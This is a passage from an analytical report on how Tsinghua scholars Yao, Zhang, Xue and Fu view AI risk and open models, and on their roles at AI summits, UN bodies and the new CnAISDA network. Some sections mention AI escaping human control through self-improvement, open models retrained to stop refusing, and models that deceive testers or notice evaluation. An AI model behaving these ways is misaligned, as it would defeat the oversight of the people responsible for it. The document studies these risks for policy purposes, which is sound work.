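One might expect this view from a former head of autonomous driving. A chatbot's false answer usually does harm only if someone acts on it, whereas a self-driving car's error can do harm directly. In a financial market or an army, the effects of an error may spread before anyone can intervene. Zhang concluded that scientists and entrepreneurs should "simultaneously develop and govern", which does not put safety above everything else.

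Two weeks earlier, Zhang had signed the IDAIS statement in Beijing, which called for a third of AI research budgets to go to safety. The two figures are shares of different totals, but for a company that spends most of its money on research, the IDAIS figure is more than three times as large. Perhaps Zhang chose the lower figure because he thought executives would accept it.

At the Boao Forum for Asia in March 2026, Zhang said that every AI agent must have a clearly responsible party, according to the headline of a news digest, *This year can be called the first year of AI intelligent entities* (2026). If an agent pays the wrong supplier or deletes a hospital's files, a person or company would have to answer for it. Governments could adopt such a rule without agreeing on when AGI will arrive. The rule would give owners a reason to supervise their agents, but compensation would be of little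 use if people lost control of a very powerful system.

Zhang explained his optimism most fully in September 2025, in a public conversation at Tsinghua with Zhu Min, a former deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund. He forecast AGI in about four years for information tasks, ten for physical tasks and 15 to 20 for biological ones. Tsinghua PBC School of Finance's *Zhu Min in Dialogue with Zhang Yaqin* (2025) describes him as "rationally optimistic" about the risks and strongly confident that AI is controllable. His reasons were that humans define the algorithms and that the three earlier industrial revolutions brought short-term difficulties but mostly good long-term results.

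Neither reason does much to answer the worry about loss of control. Humans write the procedure that trains a model but not the resulting behaviour, which is why Yao lacks the guarantees he wants. Steam engines could not mislead their operators, so their history is weak evidence that people can control a system that can. It better supports Zhang's broader claim that societies adapt to new technology. Zhang did agree with Zhu that humans evolve far more slowly than AI advances, and that aligning the two is a critical issue. He seems to recognise the problem and expect people to solve it.

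### Xue Lan

Xue turned his attention to extreme risks relatively late. In an April 2024 speech to a Chinese academic conference, he recalled that people had been less concerned about AGI in 2020, and that some technical experts then thought it too early to discuss governance at all. ChatGPT changed their minds because they now thought AGI might come much sooner. Geopolitechs (2024), a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, published the speech in English.

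He ranked the risks of AI in four levels. The lowest was harm to individuals, such as algorithmic discrimination and false information, followed by effects on jobs and income, and then threats to national security. The highest was the question of whether AGI could become uncontrollable and threaten the survival of human society. He did not answer that question, but told his audience that "we are all very concerned" about it.

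Much of the same speech was about Xue's fear that China was falling behind in AI. He complained that many of the country's more than 130 large language models were shells built around foreign open-source ones, and said that China also lacked advanced chips, good data and patient investors. Like Yao, he is concerned about dangerous AI and also wants China to build better AI.

Xue, a scholar of public policy, says more than the others about why AI is hard to govern. He argues that laws change more slowly than the technology. Companies may not know what worries regulators, who may not know what risks the companies are creating. Preventing misuse also takes far more resources than misusing AI does. Internationally, many organisations have overlapping roles and none ranks above the rest, so Beijing can regulate Chinese companies but not American ones.

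His suggestions included more safety research, cooperation with the United States, and self-regulation like that in civil aviation and nuclear power. In both industries, one operator's accident hurts every company's business, so companies have a reason to monitor each other. AI developers share that interest to some extent, but they are also competing to release the next model, and no regulator comparable to those for aircraft and reactors oversees them.

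Xue also led the drafting of a July 2024 paper by several Chinese institutions on AI safety as a global public good, according to Singer and colleagues. Two months later, Xue and the other participants in Venice signed a statement built on the same idea. The dates show that Chinese scholars were not simply adopting a Western proposal, though they don't prove that the Venice group took the idea from the Chinese paper. The idea also suits China, because if everyone benefits from safety knowledge, there is a case for sharing it with rivals even when governments restrict other technology. The argument is weaker for dangerous knowledge, such as the details of a test of whether an AI model will help with biological weapons.

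Xue gave his clearest recent account of the risks in a July 2026 interview with *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Pekingnology (2026), a newsletter on Chinese affairs, translated it. He divided the risks into malicious use or misuse, loss of control, and systemic effects on society, and called loss of control the most concerning. He said misuse and loss of control had already begun to emerge, while systemic effects were only starting to appear because society had not yet adopted AI on a truly large scale.

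The danger Xue described in most detail was an AI that improves itself in a continuous cycle, with no human engineers involved. Nobody could then know how capable it might become, and he said that people must avoid that stage. His warning is close to the Beijing red line on self-improvement, which he had signed two years earlier. He also mentioned that more people in the industry are asking whether it is time to pause. When the interviewer asked whether a pause could work, Xue talked about self-improvement instead of answering.

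Xue described AI as a possible partner, with humans as neither its masters nor its servants, but he also insisted that humanity must keep ultimate control. This makes his position hard to pin down, because a partner that can always be overruled is a partner only in a limited sense. His rule that people must never delegate value judgements to AI is clearer, although systems that screen patients or job applicants make such judgements all the time.

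### Fu Ying and the dispute over open models

Fu sees AI risk mainly as a matter of relations between states. At a panel in Paris during the week of the AI Action Summit in February 2025, she said that Chinese people usually consider safety on two levels, problems with AI already in use and risks from future systems. In *Cooperation for AI safety must transcend geopolitical interference* (Fu, 2025), she added geopolitical interference as a third. She recalled telling Henry Kissinger in 2019 that people could probably keep AI under control if China and the United States worked together. If countries instead used advanced AI against each other, she said, "the machines are more likely to gain the upper hand".

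Fu didn't explain in detail how conflict would help the machines, but her argument is plausible because rival governments might skip tests, hide accidents from each other, or hand decisions to AI to gain speed. Her account of who is to blame is one-sided, as she faults the United States for blocking Chinese technology but doesn't fault China for anything.

On the same panel, she clashed with Yoshua Bengio, her fellow signatory in Beijing and Venice. BBC's *China's ex-UK ambassador clashes with 'AI godfather' on panel* reports that she thanked him for the "very, very long" international report on AI safety that he had led, and said she hadn't finished it. Most Chinese AI companies favour open models, and DeepSeek had released a powerful one a few weeks earlier. Fu argued that openness helps people find a model's weaknesses sooner and improve it quickly. She accepted that openness carries risks,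 but was more worried by the opacity of some large companies' models.

Bengio objected that criminals could misuse open models. He conceded that, from a safety point of view, it was easier to spot problems in DeepSeek's assistant than in ChatGPT. Fu and the BBC both report this concession, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because Bengio's objection applies even to a model that works perfectly.

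Fu's argument works best for ordinary open-source software, where a programmer can read the code and correct it. A large model consists mostly of billions of numbers that nobody can read in the same way. Openness still helps, because outside researchers can study the model and run any test without asking its developer. Repairing the model is harder, because the developer can publish a safer version but cannot make anyone give up the old one.

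Bengio's argument becomes stronger as models improve. Someone who downloads a model can retrain it to stop refusing dangerous requests, and the developer can neither see this nor take the model back. This matters far more when the model can break into a power company than when it can do little harm. Yao and Zhang accepted much of this argument when they signed the London statement in April 2026. The signatories called frontier open-weight releases irreversible and the safeguards on such models fragile. Users can misuse closed models too by getting round their refusals, but a company can watch for abuse, close accounts and repair the model for everyone at once.

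Developers could reduce the opacity Fu complains of without giving criminals a copy of their models, by allowing the outside audits she endorsed in Venice. Audits would not address her other reason for favouring open source, that it fits a Chinese belief in developing AI to benefit people. Bengio has the better argument for the most dangerous systems, and Fu for weaker ones. Governments would have to test a model's abilities to know which case applies.

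### Joint texts outside IDAIS

In May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Singer and colleagues report that leading Chinese academics and company heads signed it, and name Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The statement was easy to sign because it contains no policy. Signatories could believe that extinction was likely, or only that it was possible and deserved more attention.

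Yao and Xue co-wrote *Managing Extreme AI Risks amid Rapid Progress*, a paper published in *Science* in May 2024. They and their co-authors warned of systems capable enough for large-scale misuse, or even of "an irreversible loss of human control". The paper is better evidence of what Tsinghua's scholars think than a signed statement, because authors are responsible for a paper's argument, whereas signatories only endorse a text. With so many authors, though, it is hard to know who contributed what.

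Xue told his Chinese audience about the paper in April, seven weeks before *Science* published it. Geopolitechs reports that he said he and other experts had written it because AI had reached a critical stage and the world needed to push for global governance.

Tsinghua professor Tang Jie also signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in 2025. His signature carries some weight because Zhipu, where he was chief scientist, builds the kind of model that red lines would restrict.

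### At home and abroad

Logogram's *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?* gathers warnings that are mostly in Chinese and on Chinese platforms, many of them from speeches to exclusively Chinese audiences. This is a good reason to doubt that Chinese scholars warn about AI mainly to impress foreigners, as some people suspect. But comparing what the same person has told different audiences gives a more mixed picture.

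Xue's basic message has changed little. At the end of April 2026 he spoke at a public meeting on Capitol Hill. American and Chinese scholars there jointly warned of potential existential risks from AI and called for stronger cooperation, according to I-AIIG's *Strengthening AI Governance and International Cooperation to Address Global Challenges* (2026). MIRI quotes Xue as complaining that existing regional and bilateral agreements were fragmented and less effective than they should be. Three months later he told readers of *People's Daily* that loss of control was the most concerning risk and that self-improving AI must not escape human supervision.

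His political framing did differ between the two venues. In Washington he blamed fragmented agreements. In *People's Daily* he praised Xi Jinping's vision and the Party's willingness to learn, and said there was little reason to expect more from the United States for now. He also mentioned loss of control there but not extinction, though he had raised the survival of human society with a Chinese audience in 2024. The interviewer invited much of the praise, and a Party newspaper was very unlikely to print an attack on Chinese policy.

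Zhang's statements contrast more sharply. In an interview for a Chinese business channel in early 2026, he said that in about ten years people might work only two days a week without earning less. World Internet Conference (2026) reports that he also expected AI to lengthen lives and raise living standards. In April he signed the London statement, which warned that some damage from AI-enabled cyberattacks was now likely. The two views are compatible, since an economy can grow richer while criminals become more dangerous. But someone who heard only the interview would not know that Zhang expected an emergency within a year.

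Fu's spoken remarks were blunter than the published versions. The BBC quotes her as telling the Paris panel that the Chinese move faster than the West "but it's full of problems". CISS's *Fu Ying’s Remarks on AI Safety and Governance* (2025) says only that "risks and challenges have emerged" as AI applications spread. The South China Morning Post quotes her as fearing that, if the two countries could not get along, "the probability of the machine winning will be high". Her own article gives a milder version, from her conversation with Kissinger. Fu, a former diplomat, may have softened her wording for print without changing her views.

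These comparisons are too few to prove a pattern, and the occasions and questions differed each time. They suggest that the warnings are more than a performance for foreigners, although at least Xue, in *People's Daily*, and Zhang use less urgent language when addressing a Chinese audience.

### Where the four agree and differ

| | Gravity of the risk | Open models | Main remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
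| Yao | People will be "eliminated" if they do nothing | Signed the London warning that frontier releases are irreversible | Shared standards, reproducible tests and long-term theory |
| Zhang | Controllable, but rising as AI enters machines, bodies and finance | Expects open and closed models to coexist; also signed in London | 10 percent of developers' funds for risk research; a responsible party for each agent |
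| Xue | Loss of control is the most concerning risk | Has criticised Chinese companies for repackaging foreign ones | Ultimate human control, safety research and international cooperation |
| Fu | Depends largely on whether China and the United States cooperate | Favours them because people find faults sooner | Cooperation between China and the United States |

All four accept that AI could escape human control, and all want countries to work together to prevent it. They differ most over how safe the present course is. Zhang is reassured that humans design the algorithms, but Yao is uneasy because no one has proved those designs safe. Fu sees the danger as largely political and thinks better relations between Beijing and Washington would in themselves make AI safer. For Yao, that could only be part of the answer, because two friendly governments could still build a system that neither knows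 how to control.

Their views on open models reflect different concerns as much as different opinions. Fu defended openness as a route to safety. Xue criticised companies for building shells around open models because he was worried about Chinese innovation. Zhang, according to the Tsinghua PBC School of Finance, values open source because it pools people's intelligence and speeds up applications. In July 2026, Yao called for openness about evaluation methods, which a laboratory can publish while keeping its model closed.

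A Chinese company with a very capable new model would therefore get conflicting advice from Tsinghua scholars. By Fu's reasoning, the company should release the model so that others can find its faults. The statement that Yao and Zhang signed in London implies that the company should test the model first and delay its release if it could help someone carry out a major cyberattack.

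## What role have they played at government AI summits and in United Nations bodies?

Governments choose who attends their AI summits, and UN member states vote on who joins the UN's scientific panel on AI. Tsinghua's scholars have rarely had a place at the summits or on the panel. More often, they have spoken at side events or organised meetings with UN agencies. These events can put them in contact with decision-makers but don't give them a role in the decisions.

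### The AI summits

Britain hosted the first summit at Bletchley Park on 1–2 November 2023. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) lists the organisations that had confirmed they would attend, including 46 universities, institutes and civil society groups. The list includes Berkeley, where Stuart Russell teaches, and Brookings, which had by then been talking to CISS about AI for four years, but not Tsinghua. The Chinese organisations listed are the Chinese Academy of Sciences, Alibaba, Tencent and Concordia AI, a Beijing group that works on AI safety. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #4* names the same four.

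Newsweek's *China Joins West To Talk AI Rules Amid Tech Rivalry* quotes Andrew Yao as speaking "at the summit", but this is probably a mix-up with the IDAIS meeting at Ditchley Park, whose statement CHAI published the day before the summit opened. The summit's official participant list names organisations rather than people, so he could in principle have attended as someone's guest.

Wu Zhaohui, a vice minister of science and technology, represented the Chinese government. In his speech, he called for AI to remain under human control and for developing countries to have more say in its governance. China signed the Bletchley Declaration with 27 other countries and the European Union. Xue Lan belonged to an expert committee on AI governance under Wu's ministry, so he may have advised on China's position. However, Concordia AI does not connect him with the speech.

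Tsinghua was better represented in the literature that autumn. *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* had 24 authors, including Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin and Xue. It was an early version of the paper on extreme risks that *Science* published the following May. Anyone who read the recent literature to prepare for Bletchley could have come across the three scholars' views, even without meeting them.

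Britain and South Korea co-hosted the next summit in Seoul on 21–22 May 2024. According to the UK government's *About the AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), the summit was meant to bring together governments, AI companies, academics and civil society. It is unconfirmed whether anyone from Tsinghua took part in the Seoul summit or in India's 2026 summit.

Tsinghua did send people to a different summit in Seoul, the second summit on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), in September 2024. South Korea's foreign ministry invited CISS, and CISS (2024) reports that it organised a group of Chinese experts who joined several of the smaller sessions. More than 2,000 people from 96 countries and regions attended, so the invitation was not very exclusive. But a government had asked a Tsinghua centre to bring Chinese experts to an intergovernmental meeting, which is a larger role than Tsinghua had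 at Bletchley.

Tsinghua's largest documented presence was at the AI Action Summit in Paris on 10–11 February 2025. Its scholars spoke at events around the summit, while Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing, a member of the Politburo, spoke for China as Xi Jinping's special representative. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that more than 60 signatories, including China, endorsed the final statement, and that the United States and Britain abstained.

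One of these, on 11 February, was an official side event, meaning that it was part of the summit's programme but its speakers didn't negotiate the final statement. CnAISDA hosted it and made its debut there. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes CnAISDA as more of a coalition to represent China abroad than an agency to govern AI. Xue chaired, and three other Tsinghua professors spoke: Yao, the computer scientist Tang Jie, and Shen Weixing, who directs the university's Institute of AI and Law. According to I-AIIG's *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025), over 60 experts took part and more than 140,000 people watched online.

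Yao told the audience that international cooperation on AI safety had a sound foundation and that China's research teams in the field were growing. When asked how developing countries could take part, he proposed that they hold a regular dialogue with the leading AI countries and send students and scholars on exchanges to more advanced places.

Tang divided progress towards AGI into five levels. The first is pretraining large language models, the second is alignment and reasoning, and the last three are self-learning, self-perception and consciousness. He thought AI was then moving from the second level to the third. The scale would be hard to use in a rule because it mixes engineering methods with properties nobody knows how to measure. Tang also asked for safety strategies for models, individuals and countries.

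Shen said China should have an AI law with rules on transparency, risk management and compensation for damage, all graded by risk. He said attention to security should create good conditions for innovation and not be an excuse to sacrifice development. A month later, China's legislature promised only to "strengthen legislative research" on AI that year, according to Concordia AI.

Fu Ying spoke elsewhere in Paris, at a forum run by the Tony Blair Institute, the former British prime minister's think tank. She argued with Yoshua Bengio about open models there, in a session on the science of AI safety. She later gave a speech at a closed-door dinner, according to the website China-US Focus (2025). A former vice minister can speak more freely at a private dinner than a serving vice premier can from a podium, and the other guests can ask her questions. Such private conversation is probably the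 most useful thing a Tsinghua scholar can contribute at a summit, but it leaves little public evidence.

Singapore's government invites individual researchers to its AI conference and publishes their names. The April 2025 list, in SCAI (2025), has 111 entries, including Wang Jingyu, an assistant researcher at Tsinghua, and the head of safety systems at OpenAI. So the university also takes part through junior researchers who are unknown to the press.

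### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Bengio leads, grew out of the Bletchley summit and reviews the scientific evidence. The first full edition, co-authored by 96 experts, appeared shortly before the Paris summit, and a second followed in 2026.

Outside experts contribute in two main ways. Governments nominate the members of an expert panel, who comment on drafts and can tell the writers about their governments' concerns. Senior advisers also comment on drafts, but as individual specialists who do not represent a government. Neither role makes a person responsible for every sentence. Being listed as an adviser shows that the report's leaders value a person's knowledge, but only a panel nomination shows that a government trusts that person to represent it in a scientific process.

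Tsinghua's Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin appear to have been senior advisers to the 2025 edition of the report, and the Chinese government's nominee to the panel appears to have been Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. Their roles in the 2026 edition are unconfirmed.

Fu's only connection to the report was as a reader. The BBC quotes her as saying that the Chinese translation was about 400 pages long. She said that the report received much attention in China, and that she found its point that societies and governments will decide which path AI takes "particularly thought provoking".

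### Seats on UN bodies

A scholar can take part in the UN's work on AI as an appointed member of a body, as an invited speaker, or through an institution that works with a UN agency. Only appointed members have a formal role in what a UN body writes.

UN Secretary-General António Guterres set up the High-level Advisory Body on AI in October 2023 to recommend how the world should govern the technology. Its two Chinese members both worked mainly outside Tsinghua. They were Zeng Yi, whose profile in *International Dialogues on AI Safety* lists two posts at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and Zhang Linghan, a law professor at the China University of Political Science and Law. Zeng had signed the first three IDAIS statements alongside Yao, so Yao at least knew a member of the body.

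The advisory body's September 2024 report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, recommended an independent scientific panel and a regular policy dialogue among states. The General Assembly established both in August 2025, according to Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026). Members of the advisory body therefore had a chance to help design these institutions, which they would not have had at a side event.

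Guterres recommended the new panel's 40 members, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms on 12 February 2026 by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against. UNRIC's *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel* (2026), from the UN's information centre for Western Europe, reports that the American delegate called the panel a "significant overreach" of the UN's mandate.

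Neither of the two Chinese members is known to hold a post at Tsinghua. Wang Jian founded Alibaba Cloud and has directed Zhejiang Lab since July 2023. Song Haitao is president of the Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Research Institute, which is separate from the Shanghai AI Laboratory that co-hosted an IDAIS meeting. The UN's *Panel Members* does not mention Tsinghua in either biography, though each is only three or four sentences long and could omit a visiting professorship. Fudan University's account gives the same main posts for both members.

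Panel members serve in a personal capacity, so Wang and Song do not formally represent China, though the distinction is less clear in practice. When the Assembly voted, Ukraine's delegate objected to "the expert nominated by the Russian Federation", which suggests that at least some governments had put forward names. If Beijing did the same, it either did not choose Tsinghua's best-known scholars or failed to get them appointed. The choice of Wang and Song also fits a panel that has to balance many countries and professions. China and the United States each have two members, and Wang and Song between them bring experience of cloud computing and of turning research into industrial products.

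The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026. The first finding in Fudan University's summary is that AI capabilities are improving faster than people can measure and govern them. Models may have memorised public test questions, may behave deceptively, and may notice when someone is testing them. The report also warns that autonomous agents could lead to loss of control and make it hard to say who is responsible for harm. Yao and Xue have spoken on these subjects for years, but none of the report's authors is known to be from Tsinghua.

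### Speaking at UN meetings

Tsinghua's scholars appear more often as speakers. Xue gave a keynote in April 2024 at an AI conference in Macau organised by the United Nations University (UNU), the UN's network of research institutes. I-AIIG reports that he talked about China's experience of developing and governing AI. At the end of May, Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao of CISS attended the AI for Good summit in Geneva and met staff from the Technical University of Munich, UNU and Globethics, an ethics organisation, according to CISS's *Xiao Qian and Sun Chenghao Attend the AI for Good Global Summit* (2024).

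In March 2026 Xue spoke at a consultation for the new Global Dialogue on AI Governance, the policy forum the General Assembly had created alongside the scientific panel. He said rules must prevent risks while allowing innovation, and called these "mutually reinforcing dimensions of the same agenda". He also wanted countries to make their rules compatible, as I-AIIG's *Professor Xue Lan Addresses UN Global Dialogue Consultation on AI Governance* (2026) reports.

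This message was uncontroversial at the UN, where most states worry more about missing the benefits of AI than about losing control of it. It also fits China's official position. At the February vote, China's delegate had asked the scientific panel to treat capacity-building, meaning help for countries that lack computing power and trained people, as a "core issue". Xue did not say in his March remarks that he considers loss of control the most concerning risk.

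### Working with UN agencies

I-AIIG has been building partnerships with the UN since its first year. It opened the first International AI Cooperation and Governance Forum on 18 December 2020, with the UN Development Programme (UNDP) as the forum's international supporting organisation. The speakers included a UN under-secretary-general, the head of the ITU, and officials from three Chinese ministries. Yao, Zhang Ya-Qin, Xue and Fu also took part. Tsinghua University (2020) lists Fu, who is also affiliated with CISS, as honorary dean of I-AIIG.

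The first forum covered concerns of the time, such as the use of AI to detect infections, trace contacts and recognise faces during the COVID-19 pandemic. The forum later moved beyond Beijing, and in December 2024 Tsinghua held it in Singapore with the National University of Singapore and the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology. By then the organisers were discussing an international framework for high-risk uses of AI, according to the National University of Singapore's *International AI Coorperation and Governance Forum*.

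I-AIIG also holds a forum each summer at Shanghai's World AI Conference. More than 300 people attended the forum on 18 July 2026. The China offices of UNDP and UNICEF supported it, as did UNESCO's East Asian office. UNDP's head, the former Belgian prime minister Alexander De Croo, gave the keynote. He said AI's success should be judged by whether it improved people's health care, education and farming, not by technical breakthroughs alone.

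Xue presented a draft index of AI capacity in 92 countries at the event. It measures how well a country turns computing power, data and talent into economic and social value, and how well it regulates AI. According to the draft, AI development is outpacing governance in many of them. Zhu Xufeng, dean of Tsinghua's public policy school, launched a framework for the safety of AI agents, which proposes ways to assess their abilities and classify threats. The framework is only at version 1.0, according to I-AIIG's *Tsinghua WAIC 2026 From Consensus to Action* (2026). It is more closely related to concerns about losing control of AI than Xue's index, which is more likely to interest a development agency.

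The most permanent link is the UNU Hub for Promoting Ethical and Responsible Artificial Intelligence Development, which opened at I-AIIG in 2026. Tshilidzi Marwala, UNU's rector and a UN under-secretary-general, signed the agreement with Yang Bin, a vice chancellor of the Tsinghua University Council. Liang Zheng of I-AIIG coordinates the hub with Jaimee Stuart of UNU's institute in Macau. The hub will study how to monitor AI risks and evaluate AI ethics, publish in a UNU book series, and train policymakers. Plans include a double master's degree and internships that prepare students for careers in international organisations.

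The hub gives Tsinghua the UN's name and contacts in developing countries, but no authority over governments, since UNU does research and teaching. UNU also opened a hub in Shanghai, on AI and finance, and one at Lingnan University in Hong Kong in 2025, according to *United Nations University and Tsinghua University launch the UNU Hub* (2026), a notice from CAST, China's national association for science and technology. I-AIIG reported that Marwala had earlier described a memorandum with the institute as the foundation for "a United Nations AI Center". If he meant the project that became the hub, the result is more modest than that name suggested.

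### Geneva and New York, 2026

The Global Dialogue held its first session in Geneva on 6–7 July 2026. On the opening day, I-AIIG and the Simon Institute held an official side event on scientific cooperation, which nearly 200 people attended. The speakers included Maria Ressa, the Nobel laureate who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel with Bengio; Song Haitao, the panel member from Shanghai; and Shen Jian, China's deputy permanent representative to the UN in Geneva. Stephen Clare represented the *International AI Safety Report* as its lead writer.

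Xue proposed "safe zones" for international research in areas that serve the common good, such as AI safety. I-AIIG's summary doesn't define the term, but his other remarks suggest he meant fields in which governments agree to let scientists meet, share results and work together even while restricting cooperation elsewhere. He said that geopolitical tensions should not constrain scientific work and that excluding researchers because of their nationality harms humanity as a whole.

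Governments would have to agree on what belongs inside such a zone. Methods for detecting whether a model is deceiving its testers are a good candidate, because one country loses little if another country's models become more honest. Tests of a model's skill at cyberattacks are a harder case, because their details could help an attacker. A laboratory that studies the safety of the strongest models needs access to them, which companies and governments may refuse to give foreigners. Xue's proposal would be easiest to try with a short list of topics that need no access to secret models.

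At the same event, Stuart Russell used a similar phrase, "safe envelope", for the internationally agreed limits he wanted governments to place on how AI systems may behave. Xue, by contrast, was asking governments to protect researchers. The two ideas could support each other, because scientists from rival countries would have to work together to check whether a system stays within the limits.

Xue also called for national AI safety institutions to work more closely together. I-AIIG (2026) reports that the speakers generally agreed that stronger collaboration was needed, but it reports no commitment by any government to create a safe zone. Around the Dialogue, I-AIIG also held a closed-door roundtable on frontier AI and a session on a new UN regulation for automated driving.

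On 23 September, during the UN General Assembly, a session called "Governing AI in the Real World" took place at UNU's policy research centre in New York. I-AIIG lists it among its forums and describes it as an official affiliate session of Digital@UNGA, a series of events about technology. ITU's *Affiliate Sessions* (2026), however, defines such sessions as "independently organized, partner-led events". The UN put the session on its programme but did not adopt its conclusions.

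### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which is separate from the UN, launched in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. Tsinghua's scholars have no documented role in it so far, although I-AIIG republished an article calling the launch a potentially important moment in global AI governance, and speakers at I-AIIG's forum on 18 July discussed the new body.

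I-AIIG usually publicises its partnerships, so its silence is some evidence, though not proof, that it has none with WAICO. WAICO is new and may still be choosing advisers. If it creates an expert committee, Xue would be an obvious candidate. A seat there would differ from one on the UN panel, since WAICO may follow China's priorities more closely.

### What hosting achieves without a seat

Wang and Song, unlike Xue, have a say in the wording of a report that goes to all 193 UN member states. They keep this role until February 2029, whether or not they are invited to conferences. Their power is limited, however, because each is one of 40 authors and the panel assesses evidence but does not prescribe policies. Its mandate also excludes military AI.

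Hosting an event lets an institute choose the subject and the guests. In Geneva, I-AIIG could present Xue's proposal to a co-chair of the panel, one of the panel's two Chinese members, and a Chinese diplomat together. Arranging separate meetings with them would have taken Xue much longer. But guests can agree politely without acting on the proposal. I-AIIG counts participants and online viewers, which doesn't show whether any of them changed a text or a policy because of what they heard.

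UN agencies also influence what their partners talk about. UNDP and UNICEF exist to help poor countries and children, so an institute that wants their support has good reason to organise sessions on training and access to technology. I-AIIG's UN events discuss safety, but the partnerships probably draw the institute towards development, which is also the emphasis Beijing prefers at the UN.

A seat on the UN panel may matter less for addressing loss of control than it seems. At the Paris side event, Duncan Cass-Beggs of the Centre for International Governance Innovation, a Canadian think tank, argued that extreme risks depend mainly on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology. The United States, one of those countries, voted against the panel. A Tsinghua scholar on the panel could help write a warning and still have no influence on US policy.

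Hosting may yet affect the panel's work, because the panel plans further thematic briefs that are to take account of the Global Dialogue's results. Xue could submit evidence on agents or research cooperation before the next session, in New York in May 2027, though the panel would be free to ignore it.

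## How did Tsinghua come to house China's counterpart to the national AI safety institutes?

Tsinghua provides the address and telephone number of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which represents China to foreign AI safety institutes. CnAISDA debuted in Paris in February 2025, fifteen months after Britain and the United States announced their institutes. In the meantime, several Chinese groups competed to represent China.

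Much of what is known about this competition comes from the Carnegie study that Singer, Karson Elmgren and Oliver Guest published on 16 June 2025. They conducted dozens of interviews and surveyed hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. Elmgren and Guest had already written about possible Chinese counterparts in October 2024, when outsiders did not yet know which would succeed.

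The researchers couldn't determine exactly how CnAISDA relates to the government from either documents or interviews. Documents can establish dates and official wording, and interviews can reveal rivalries that nobody wrote about. But people who helped build the organisation have reason to present it as important, and readers can't check what they said in private. The researchers are suitably cautious about the events of 2024, writing that various groups "appeared to be making bids" and describing the talk of a coming Chinese institute as rumours.

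### The contest of 2024

China signed the Bletchley Declaration in November 2023, agreeing to support an "internationally inclusive network" of research on frontier AI safety, according to DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025). But China had no AI safety institute of its own, and for months it showed no sign of planning one.

The idea of a Chinese AI safety institute came up in public in June 2024, during a panel on AI safety at BAAI's annual conference in Beijing. Several Chinese panellists spoke enthusiastically about it in reply to comments from fellow panellist Max Tegmark, an MIT professor who heads the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit.

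A month later the Party leadership gave them something to cite when the Third Plenum, a meeting that sets economic and social plans for the next five years, adopted the goal of "establishing an AI safety supervision and regulation system". The decision listed this goal alongside public safety matters such as pandemics and cybersecurity, but did not specify which AI risks it covered. The official explanation mentioned employment, privacy and international relations. A senior official from Jiangsu Province went further in *People's Daily* and called for research on "frontier safety technology".

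Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences was the most visible competitor. He announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network" in June 2024 and later led the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance (Beijing-AISI), which started in September and works like a safety institute for the city. A group with a similar name had started in Shanghai in July. People also set up websites claiming to represent a Chinese AISI.

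In a speech at the United Nations in September 2024, Zeng showed a slide that mentioned a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network", which he presented as roughly equivalent to a safety institute. The name is a literal translation of the Chinese name that CnAISDA now uses. DigiChina also found a website with the same Chinese name, which the Internet Archive first captured that month. The site listed no people or organisations. So the name, and probably the plan for a network, existed at least five months before the Paris launch, and one of the first people to mention it in public was from outside Tsinghua.

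China had no AI safety institute in November 2024, when the US Commerce Department convened the International Network of AI Safety Institutes for the first time, in San Francisco. The network's ten members included Kenya and Singapore but not China, though individual Chinese experts joined some of the meetings. According to DigiChina, observers privately discussed three explanations for China's absence. Its bureaucracy might have moved too slowly, the organisers might have wanted only like-minded partners, or Chinese officials might have feared announcing an institute and then not being invited.

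Canada, France and India had meanwhile set up institutes without building new agencies, each by dividing the work among existing organisations. That model suited China, where institutions in Beijing and Shanghai had competing claims. Singer and colleagues argue that a network meant the government did not have to "pick winners". Their interpretation fits the result well, since most of the strong candidates became members.

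### The launch in Paris

CnAISDA appeared on the official list of side events for the Paris summit as "the Chinese equivalent of the AI Safety Institute". Two institutes led by Tsinghua professors, Yao's Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and Xue's I-AIIG, organised its launch on 11 February 2025. CAICT and a laboratory of the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) each sent a speaker.

Xue told the audience that CnAISDA would represent China in dealings with safety institutes around the world. The body was modelled partly on British and American institutes, but according to I-AIIG, Xue described it as a way of implementing the Global AI Governance Initiative, which the Chinese government had issued in 2023. Tegmark, who had helped to start the public discussion in Beijing eight months earlier, also spoke and argued that powerful AI systems should meet strict safety standards before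 deployment, as new medicines must.

February 2025 is a better founding date for CnAISDA than June 2025, which some sources give, perhaps because the Carnegie study came out that month. In 2026 I-AIIG still gave the Paris summit as the official launch, and DigiChina had described CnAISDA's website and members on 6 February 2025, five days before the event.

Neither DigiChina nor the Carnegie researchers identify who made Tsinghua the contact point. Perhaps nobody formally chose it. The network had no office, so it needed a member to handle correspondence from abroad, and Yao's and Xue's institutes were already organising its first event.

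### Members, experts and the state

The network has eight published members.

| Member | Type | Relevance to CnAISDA |
|---|---|---|
| Tsinghua University | University | Contact point; home of Yao, Xue and Xu Wei |
| Peking University | University | Academic research |
| Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute | Research institute | Co-organised the launch; Yao is dean |
| Institute of Automation, Chinese Academy of Sciences | State research institute | Zeng Yi's institute at the time of the launch |
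| Beijing Academy of AI (BAAI) | Government-backed research centre | Brings together AI researchers and developers in Beijing |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory | State-backed laboratory | Tests frontier models |
| China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT) | Research body under MIIT | Tests models and helps to set standards |
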